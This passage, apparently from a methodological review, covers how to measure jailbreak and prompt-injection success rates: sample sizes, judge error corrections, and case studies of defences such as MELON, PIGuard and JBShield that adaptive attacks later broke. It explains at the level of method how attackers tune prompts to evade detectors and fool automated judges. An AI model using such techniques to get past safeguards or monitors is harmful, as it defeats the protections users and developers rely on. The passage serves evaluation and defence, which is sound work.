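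Any choice that affects all the results together causes the same problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors for evaluations using AI judges were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Ordinary intervals also contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. More data narrows the interval but doesn't correct any shift in its centre caused by using a single judge or attacker, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value.

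### How many goals does a comparison need?

A test's power is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. For a paired comparison at the usual 5% significance level, the number of goals needed for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the per-goal differences and δ is the true difference that the tester wants to detect. With s = 0.40 and δ = 0.08, this gives about 196 goals. Detecting a difference of 4 points takes four times as many, or about 785.

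With 200 goals, the test would detect a true difference of 4 points only 29% of the time. When it did, it would overstate the difference, because only measured differences above 5.5 points count as significant. A surprisingly large gap between two similar models on a small test may be overstated for the same reason.

Miller splits s² into parts so that the tester can choose the number of runs as well:

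s² = ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B.

Here ω² is the variance of the true per-goal differences, σ²_A and σ²_B are the run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per goal on each model. With the earlier values of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09, five runs per goal give s² = 0.16 and require 196 goals. One run per goal would require 392 goals, and even unlimited runs would require 147. Single runs on 392 goals take far fewer runs in total than five runs on 196, but twice as many goals have to be written.

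Miller's own example, which uses different values, needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. With s = 0.40, a set of 100 jailbreak requests can reliably detect differences as small as about 11 points, and a set of 500 can detect differences as small as about 5. The relevant differences are even smaller for very robust models. Distinguishing a success rate of 2% from one of 1% with one run per goal takes about 2,300 goals if the two models' results are unrelated.

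These formulas count only goals and runs, so they do not allow for differences between attackers.

### Comparing whole curves

An interval at one budget can be misleading if the models' success curves cross. The bootstrap extends easily to whole curves. Each resample of the goals gives a new pair of curves and a difference between them at every budget. The middle 95% of the differences at each budget form a band around the measured difference.

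This band is correct for a budget chosen in advance, but it is too narrow if the tester searches the curve for a budget at which the models differ, since each budget is another chance for a false alarm. To correct for this, the tester finds each resample's largest deviation from the measured difference at any budget, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations then replaces 1.96 for the whole curve. It is usually not much larger than 1.96, because results at neighbouring budgets come from the same runs and tend to move together.

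Some testers may prefer a single number, such as the average difference over all budgets from 1 to 100. This works well when one model is more robust at every budget. If the curves cross, the average can be close to zero even though each model is clearly better at some budgets, so the tester should show the curves too.

### Many models, many comparisons

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested all 21 pairs of seven models at the 5% level and found 14 significant differences, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If all seven models were equally robust, 21 such tests would produce about one false difference on average. Fourteen is far more than that, so most of the differences are probably real, but the uncorrected tests can't show which ones.

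The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 21 pairs, each interval extends 3.04 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The interval in the worked comparison would widen to 8 ± 8.6 points, which includes zero.

Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more differences. The tester sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if the models were equal. The smallest must be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20 and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. The worked comparison has a p-value of 0.0047, so it would pass only if at least eleven pairs with smaller p-values had already passed.

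Making fewer comparisons is often better. A buyer who is considering replacing one product needs only the six comparisons between that product and the other models, not all 21. The tester has to choose the comparisons before seeing the results.

### Showing that two models are equally robust

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equally robust. The test with three attackers per model gave an interval from −5.6 to 21.6 points, which is compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

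To claim equivalence, the tester first chooses the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 5 points. If the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, the two models are equivalent by that standard. The 90% interval is correct because the tester runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Suppose the measured difference is 1 point with a standard error of 2.8. The 90% interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7, which extends past 5, so the test is inconclusive. With s = 0.40, the tester would need about 550 goals for an 80% chance of showing that two equal models are equivalent.

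A developer who wants to show that a new version is no weaker than the old one needs only one of the two tests, so a large improvement does not count against the claim.

Testers must fix the margin before the test, because anyone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin that contains it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its bounds in advance. It also compares a model with itself, where any difference must be a false alarm, and includes cases with a known difference, which the method should detect. An attack tester could do the same by entering one model twice under different names and adding a version with weakened safeguards.

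### Intervals in the MemForm benchmark

A benchmark from October 2026 gives a good idea of current practice. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested six models on attacks that corrupt an AI agent's long-term memory, for example by adding false records or changing the order in which the agent processes real ones. The attacks are fixed in advance, so there is no variation between attackers to measure. These are the average success rates over five kinds of attack, in the version where the agent chooses from a list of actions:

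| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.2% | 32.3% to 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 52.6% | 49.6% to 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 55.9% to 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.3% | 64.5% to 70.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.7% | 68.8% to 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.0% | 81.7% to 86.2% |

Pan and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. They resampled whole test cases rather than individual questions to the agent, because some cases contain several questions. This is better than what most attack studies do.

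Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2 overlap, but combining the two standard errors gives a difference of 4.4 ± 3.9 points, which excludes zero. With a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs, the interval widens to 4.4 ± 5.9 and includes zero. Pan and colleagues say that their intervals are not formal tests between pairs of models, and a proper comparison would use the differences on each case.

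The intervals for the averages are probably also too narrow. The 1,016 cases come from only 235 scenario families, and one family can supply cases for several kinds of attack. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is almost exactly as wide as it would be if results for the five kinds were independent. If results from the same family had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen from about ± 2.9 to ± 4 points. Resampling whole families would account for this correlation.

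Each model's rate also uses a different set of questions. Pan and colleagues count only questions that the model answers properly both without any memory and with an uncorrupted memory. When agents answered in their own words, this left between 57% and 79% of questions, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded on 65.0% of the counted questions for DeepSeek and 61.9% for Qwen, which makes DeepSeek the weaker model by this measure. As a share of all questions, however, confirmed successes were lower for DeepSeek, at 37.2% against 42.1%. Both measures are correct, and a confidence interval doesn't settle which one to compare. Comparing the models on the questions that both answered properly would at least give them the same test.

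### Attacks outside the tested distribution

The methods in this section estimate what would happen if somebody repeated the test with new goals, runs or attackers of the same kind. They don't cover a different kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish sampling variation, which intervals and significance tests address, from systematic mismeasurement, which those methods don't.

The difference can be very large. In the tests by Feng and colleagues described earlier, ADV-LLM succeeded on 75.2% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini, with a 95% Wilson interval from 68% to 81%, but Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on every one of the same requests. The interval was a reasonable estimate of ADV-LLM's success rate on similar requests, and testing ADV-LLM on 10,000 requests would only have narrowed it around roughly 75%.

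The same applies to the bound for zero successes. If an attacker fails on all 72 scenarios, the 4.1% bound holds only for that attacker, budget and kind of scenario. Somebody who discovers a new technique the next day may succeed on most of them.

As a rough check, a tester who has used several families of attack can leave out one family at a time and see whether results from the others predict its success rate. Large errors suggest that the comparison depends heavily on which families the tester included. Small errors are less reassuring, because the check can only use attacks the tester already knows.

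## Correcting for mistakes in judging success

The intervals in the previous section do not account for judges' mistakes. If a judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, two equally robust models can appear to differ in robustness.

### How errors change the measured rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If a single attempt succeeds with true probability α, then on average

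measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally robust models look different. Attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On model A it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and on model B a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The measured rates are

- model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
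- model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%.

The judge's errors account for the whole 14-point gap, but a tester who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both models would not suspect this. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case. Two judges often misclassified a distinctive type of safe response from Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

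A judge's error rate also depends on the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into rare languages and sent them to Vicuna, a judge that looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 attacks as successful. A person who read the replies found that 31 of them only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. In 150 cases of the fiction-based attack DeepInception, a trained classifier counted no successes, while a language-model judge counted 56.

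False positives matter most for robust models, because nearly all attacks on them fail. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. If the true attack success rate is 50%, the measured rate is 46%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the measured rate is 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

### How accurate are judges on attacked models?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies. One was the classifier that comes with the HarmBench request set, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. The accuracy figures that Gao reports imply these rates:

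| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR on the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The small models would probably have done better with a more carefully written prompt, and the replies come from the classifier's own validation set, which favours the classifier. But the range from 3% to 53% shows that an ASR means little unless the reader knows which judge was used. Gao also found that adding harmless framing around a harmful reply reversed between 57% and 100% of the small models' correct verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. A target that often surrounds harmful answers with polite disclaimers could therefore look more robust than it is.

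*A Coin Flip for Safety* covers more attacks and models. It tested five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) It then tested four other judges on a balanced set of these replies, and they averaged about 57% accuracy. Moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not help much.

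That figure covers only replies that had already convinced one judge, so it leaves out most of the plain refusals that judges find easy to classify. It is better evidence of how far to trust a claimed success than of how often judges are wrong overall.

Results are better in the most recent test on leading commercial models. Timm and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply passes three automated evaluators, one each for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. On 600 replies labelled by their own red-teamers, the combined verdict matched the human labels 89% of the time, with an FPR of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. The FPR was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model. The evaluators missed 33% of real successes in biology and 11% in hacking.

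These figures may slightly overstate the evaluators' accuracy, because the team re-examined the human labels only where they disagreed with the automated verdict, and any changes there could only increase agreement. Even so, the high false-negative rate suggests that the team's leaderboard undercounts successful attacks. If the same error rates applied to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% measured rate that the team requires for a universal jailbreak.

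### Why repeated attempts multiply false positives

A judge with a low error rate per attempt can still be badly wrong about ASR@k, because a single false positive is enough to count a goal as broken. If a model never gives way and the judge's errors are independent, the share of goals that the judge counts as broken after k attempts is 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ:

| Attempts per goal | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.5% | FPR 2% |
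|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

If the judge has a false positive rate of 0.5%, a perfectly robust model appears to fail on 39% of goals after 100 attempts. This figure is lower if the judge's errors are concentrated on a few goals, but an attack success rate that rises with the number of attempts is not, on its own, evidence that the attack works.

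Successes that appear only after many attempts deserve the most suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, derives the probability that an apparent success is false, assuming that the checker never misses a real one:

(1 − α) × FPR / observed success rate.

With a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 10% of apparent successes are false on a goal where one attempt in 20 seems to work, and about half are false where one in 100 does. More sampling does not remove the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this for programs that a model keeps rewriting until they pass a set of tests. Flawed programs also pass, and resampling cannot make a passing program more likely to be correct.

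#### Attackers that learn to fool the judge

An adaptive attacker makes this worse because it searches for whatever earns a high score. If the judge provides the score, the search will find the judge's weaknesses as well as the target's. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automatic judges too, because these are also machine-learning models. In their tests of two jailbreak defences, the score that guided the attacker included the HarmBench classifier's verdict. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

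*A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. One of the four judges did slightly worse than chance at separating harmful from harmless replies to this attack. In the same study, people did not rate flagged replies from later in the attacks' searches as more harmful than earlier ones. This is partly because the study included only replies that a judge had already flagged, so the result doesn't show that longer searches are useless.

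A fixed false positive rate measured on ordinary replies will be too low when an attacker optimises against the judge, so the tester has to measure the rate on replies from the attack itself.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows both error rates, solving the formula for α gives the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A in the example, the corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for model B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 50%, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

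Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of attacks it labels successful that really are. This can work when the human labels come from the same test, but precision falls as the target becomes more robust. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 84% on Gao's replies, where 45% were harmful. If it had the same error rates on a model with a true success rate of 2%, the measured ASR would be about 18%. Multiplying that by 84% gives 15%, while the full correction gives 2%. Precision also doesn't account for successes that the judge missed.

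#### Choosing which replies to label

To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. The TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged, and the FPR is the share of harmless replies it flagged. Chouldechova and colleagues advise reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack.

Testers often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, because a random sample from a robust model contains few successes. This distorts the TPR and FPR unless the tester weights the results. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies. People label all 100 flagged replies and 100 unflagged ones, and find that 90 of the flagged replies and 10 of the unflagged ones are harmful. Counting every label equally gives a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and a corrected ASR of zero. But each unflagged reply in the sample represents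 nine in the test. Weighting for this gives a TPR of 50%, an FPR of 1.2% and a corrected ASR of 18%, which is right. Two thirds of the sample used by Timm and colleagues was balanced in this way, and their published rates seem to count all 600 replies equally, so those rates are not suitable for direct use in the formula.

#### A wider interval

The error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty widens the interval. If M is the measured rate on n independent attempts, and people labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless replies, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

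√[ M(1 − M)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 attempts, and labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies give a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The corrected rate is 17.6%, with an interval of ± 5.2 points. The uncorrected 20% has an interval of only ± 2.5 points, but it is centred on the wrong rate. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the FPR, so labelling more harmless replies helps most. A rule from Lee and colleagues gives a split of nearly three harmless replies to each harmful one here, which would narrow the interval to ± 4.8 points with the same 200 labels. If several attempts share a goal, the first term should be the clustered variance from the previous section.

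For very robust models, it may be better to ignore the judge's verdicts and have people label a random sample of replies. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge that is 95% accurate on both kinds of reply gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels only if the true success rate is between about 6% and 94%.

#### Correct each attempt before combining them

The TPR and FPR describe verdicts on single attempts, so the tester has to apply the correction before combining attempts into ASR@k. For example, the perfectly robust model appears to fail on 39% of goals after 100 attempts. If the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 0.5%, correcting the 39% gives (0.39 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005), or about 43%, which is further from the true value of zero. Correcting the rate per attempt gives (0.005 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0, so ASR@100 is also zero.

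Goals differ in difficulty, so the tester would ideally correct each goal's success rate separately, but results for a single goal are very noisy. In the same example, about 30% of goals would have exactly one flagged attempt in 100, and each would get a small positive success rate after correction. If the tester sets the negative rates to zero and combines the rest, ASR@100 still comes out at about 20%. A more reliable method is to fit one distribution of success probabilities to all the goals, as in the forecasts discussed earlier, and include the judge's error rates in the model. In this model, the judge flags each attempt on goal i with probability FPR + (TPR − FPR) × pᵢ.

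None of this works for attempts within an adaptive run, because they are not independent. Instead, the tester can estimate how often the final verdict on a run is wrong by having people review a sample of complete runs. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects which reply to judge. The resulting error rates apply only to the attack and budget used in those runs.

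### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies every error when the two rates are close. On the balanced set in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an accuracy of 57% means a difference of 0.14, and dividing by that makes any error about seven times larger. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success, so no formula can recover the success rate from them. The corrected rate can also be negative, for example when the judge flags 1% of attempts and its estimated FPR is 2%. The tester should then report zero with an upper limit.

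Using one set of error rates for two models is particularly risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

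| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave a worse result than no correction and put the wrong model far ahead. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

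PPI++ starts from the success rate that people found in a random sample of one model's replies. It then adjusts that rate by comparing the judge's results on the sample with those on all the replies, giving the adjustment little weight if the judge is poor. It chose the right model here, although its interval missed the true difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that such methods give tighter intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues point out that these methods become biased if the labelled sample has a different true success rate from the test. PPI++ therefore suits testers who can label a random sample of each model's replies, but not those who want to reuse old labels.

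Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, with intervals, before comparing corrected scores. Similar values don't guarantee a correct comparison. In mathematics, the judges performed about equally well on both models, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two models that were practically equal.

### Reducing the errors

A correction is only as good as the labels behind it, so it helps to make fewer errors in the first place.

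#### Human review of claimed successes

For robust models, the most reliable remedy is to have people check every reply that the judge marks as a success. A test with 100 attempts on each of 100 goals and an FPR of 0.5% produces at most about 50 false positives, which one person can read in a day. With 10,000 attempts per goal, there could be 5,000. If a reviewer rejects a success, the attacker should resume its run, because stopping there would hide any real success later. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first, which gives reviewers more chances to find a real success.

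To estimate how many successes the judge missed, the tester should label a random sample of unflagged replies as well as reviewing the flagged ones, though a small sample gives limited reassurance. If people find no harmful reply among 300 unflagged ones, 1% of all unflagged replies could still be harmful, or about 100 missed successes in a test of 10,000 attempts. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In Gao's study, two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 replies, and harmless framing misled one of them in two of the five disagreements.

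#### Checks on real actions

In agent tests, a program can often check whether the agent took the harmful action, such as sending an email. Nasr and colleagues used a test environment that does this. These checks avoid most arguments about wording, but they need a precise definition of success, as the doubtful code-approval cases in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues showed.

AI judges that read the record of an agent's actions can also be accurate. In the final evaluation in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked the AI verdicts against the agent's actions and agreed with 98% of them. Every error was a false success, and half of the sample consisted of claimed successes, so about 4% of the claimed successes were false.

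#### Panels of judges

Requiring several judges to agree reduces false positives but misses more real successes. If three judges each had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and their errors were independent, requiring all three to agree would give a TPR of 73% and an FPR of about 0.01%. But real judges share many errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, and when three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too, so a panel of judges can't replace human labels.

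#### Separate judges for search and scoring

The judge that scores the final results should not be the one that guides the attacker. *ADVERSA* (2026) goes further and never shows the attacker any judge's scores, but this would weaken search attacks that depend on graded feedback. Scoring the final results with a second judge keeps this feedback, and works best if the two judges have different weaknesses. The Generation Exploitation study trained its selecting model and its judge in the same way on similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the final judge for selection too, ASR rose only modestly, possibly because the two models made many of the same mistakes. If so, separating them had offered little protection.

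## Defences reported as strong and later broken

The sharpest conflicts between published results mostly come from differences between attackers, though judging errors can also shift a success rate a long way. Developers add a defence to a model, such as a filter or extra training, and report that almost no attacks succeed. Other researchers then attack the same defence and succeed more than 90% of the time. Both figures can be accurate because the attackers had very different abilities.

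### The precedent in image classification

The same thing happened with image classifiers several years earlier. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and by 2018 many papers claimed to have solved this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, which standard attacks use to decide how to change each pixel. New attacks that worked around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

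Many researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke another thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. In the same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and all but one were less robust than reported. AutoAttack became a common minimum test, but researchers should also use attacks designed for their particular defence.

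Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues point out that algorithms needing little compute broke image defences far more effectively than any person could, while automated attacks on language models are slow, compute-intensive and often less effective than human experts. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

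### The twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in 2026. They used all four families of attack described earlier, though not every family on every defence. These are some of the results against AI agents:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
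| Spotlighting | Marks which text the agent should trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens outside text with a separate classifier | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 23% | 76%, then 95% |

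For all five, the attacker and the budget changed. The fixed attack was a known template, while the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and adjust after each one. Scoring stayed essentially the same, with a program checking whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also changed in some cases. Against PIGuard, the search had access to the classifier's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker often can't see. The clearest evidence of the effect of such knowledge comes from MELON, where the search had a 76% success rate with no information about the defence and 95% once the attacker model was given MELON's design and code. With 80 scenarios, the difference is about 19 ± 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

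For the jailbreak tests, Nasr and colleagues used a different kind of attacker, a model trained with reinforcement learning and given the section of each defence's paper that explains the method. It had 32 sessions of five attempts on each request. It succeeded on 100% of requests against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when a reply becomes harmful, and on 98% against RPO, which adds a protective prompt.

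#### Comparing each defence with no defence

The contrast between 1% and 95% gives a poor idea of how much a defence helps, because most undefended models also do much worse against the search than against a fixed template. Nasr and colleagues report the undefended results too:

| System | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
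| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

Spotlighting appeared to do almost nothing on Gemini, even against the fixed template. The 1% figure comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template 95% of the time. A control run without Spotlighting would have prevented anyone from crediting it with the low rate.

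MetaSecAlign is a more serious case of a misleading test. Its developers trained it from Llama-3.3 70B, which cut the template's success rate from 35% to 5% but the search's only from 100% to 96%. The original 2% was probably a fair measurement of known attacks, but it did not predict how the model would handle new ones.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which is too strong a summary of their results. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The difference is about 28 ± 14 percentage points if the two sets of results are independent, and it remains significant after a correction for all 28 combinations of model and added defence. The search ran only once per scenario, so it would be worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

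### Separating adaptation from persistence

A search with 800 queries is more persistent than a fixed template tried once, as well as more adaptive. As with Generation Exploitation and GCG, some of the gap would exist even if the attacker learned nothing. One way to separate the two effects is to develop attacks against the undefended model, where the attacker can optimise freely but can't adjust to the defence, and then use them on the defended one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) does this in its non-adaptive tests on Gemini 2.0.

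Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, compared this kind of attack with an adaptive one. They tested eight defences on an agent built from Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on one built from Llama-3-8B, using 100 cases. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. For two defences, they also report what happened when they tuned the attack without the defence in place:

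| Defence | Agent | Tuned without the defence | Tuned against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 | 8% | 54% |

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of random characters. Paraphrasing rewrites outside text before the agent reads it. Both defences stop many attacks that weren't designed for them, but attacks adapted to them regain most of the lost success rate. The effect of adapting is easier to isolate for paraphrasing, because the adaptive attack on the perplexity filter also used a different algorithm to produce more natural text.

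The defences that detect injections failed in a similar way. A trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent. After Zhan and colleagues tuned the attacks to fool both the detector and the agent, it flagged 1% of them on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama 3 agent.

These are worst-case results for small, old models. The attacker had full access to the weights of both the agent and the defence, which only the developer has for most commercial systems. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone, and they suggest that combinations might be stronger. But their attacks could also have been stronger. They optimised only the agent's first action after it read the injected text, although stealing data took two actions, and the second showed the least improvement.

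The baseline for the 50% figure is the success rate of the original, untuned attacks on undefended agents, which was 56% on Vicuna and 9% on Llama 3. Several adaptive attacks did better against a defended agent than the original attacks did against an undefended one. Tuning would also strengthen attacks on undefended agents, so this doesn't mean the defences made the agents weaker.

### JBShield and its developers' own adaptive test

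JBShield later failed even though its developers had tested it against adaptive attacks. It checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. A second component then adjusts the model's activity to make a refusal more likely.

*JBShield* (2025) reports that its defence reduced the average success rate of nine jailbreaks on five models from 61% to 2%. The developers then modified three attacks to interfere with the two signals the defence relies on. Average success rates stayed between 0.4% and 4.0%, and none of the attacks worked on Llama-3-8B. Each result came from 50 prompts, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

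Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the same Llama model with 100 harmful requests and full knowledge of the defence. They report success rates of up to 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the complete system. The original and new tests both used gradient attacks aimed at JBShield's signals and the same automated judge. The main difference was the attack's design. Derya and Sunar noticed that suppressing one signal was enough, because JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both. They could not check why the original attack had failed, because its developers had not published the code or the exact objective.

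The new rates somewhat overstate success across all 100 requests because they leave out the 12 for which the attack produced no candidate text. Those 12 should count as failures, so the attack succeeded on 47 of 100 requests against the detector and 27 of 100 against the complete system. The 53.4% rate is also the best of five configurations, which averaged 46.2%.

Of the new attacks, the combined attack and the best one aimed only at the detector each succeeded on 47 of the full 100 requests. Derya and Sunar report a higher rate for the combined attack (53.4% against 50.0%) only because they divide by the number of requests for which each attack produced a candidate, which was 94 for the detector-only attack and smaller for the combined one. They use this difference to argue that an attack must both weaken the model's tendency to refuse and evade the detector.

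JBShield's claim to near-total robustness on this model still does not hold, because even a 27% attack success rate is far above what its developers' adaptive tests suggested. The attack also succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time when the detector was recalibrated with five different amounts of data.

### Later tests with lower rates

Some newer studies report much lower success against the same or similar defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Against MetaSecAlign on the Qwen model, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 12.5% of the time. The most successful attack on each of PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against MetaSecAlign.

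The undefended results suggest that the attacks were less effective in this study, not that the defences were better. He and colleagues used a search with the settings from Nasr and colleagues, and it succeeded on only 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen, even though they had chosen those cases because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded every time on two larger undefended models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3 70B.

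He and colleagues also introduce a defence, RETA, which trains an agent to check that each action follows from the user's request. On Qwen, attacks against it succeeded 2.9% of the time on average. The search, which was the most effective attack, succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% without a defence. This is promising, but 7.5% is three successes in 40 cases, with an exact 95% interval from 1.6% to 20.4%. RETA's own developers also chose and ran the attacks, and JBShield's results looked at least as good at that stage.

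Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement may have better prospects. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that kept changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets that the developer can specify in advance, but it would be harder to write one that catches every reply that might help somebody commit fraud.

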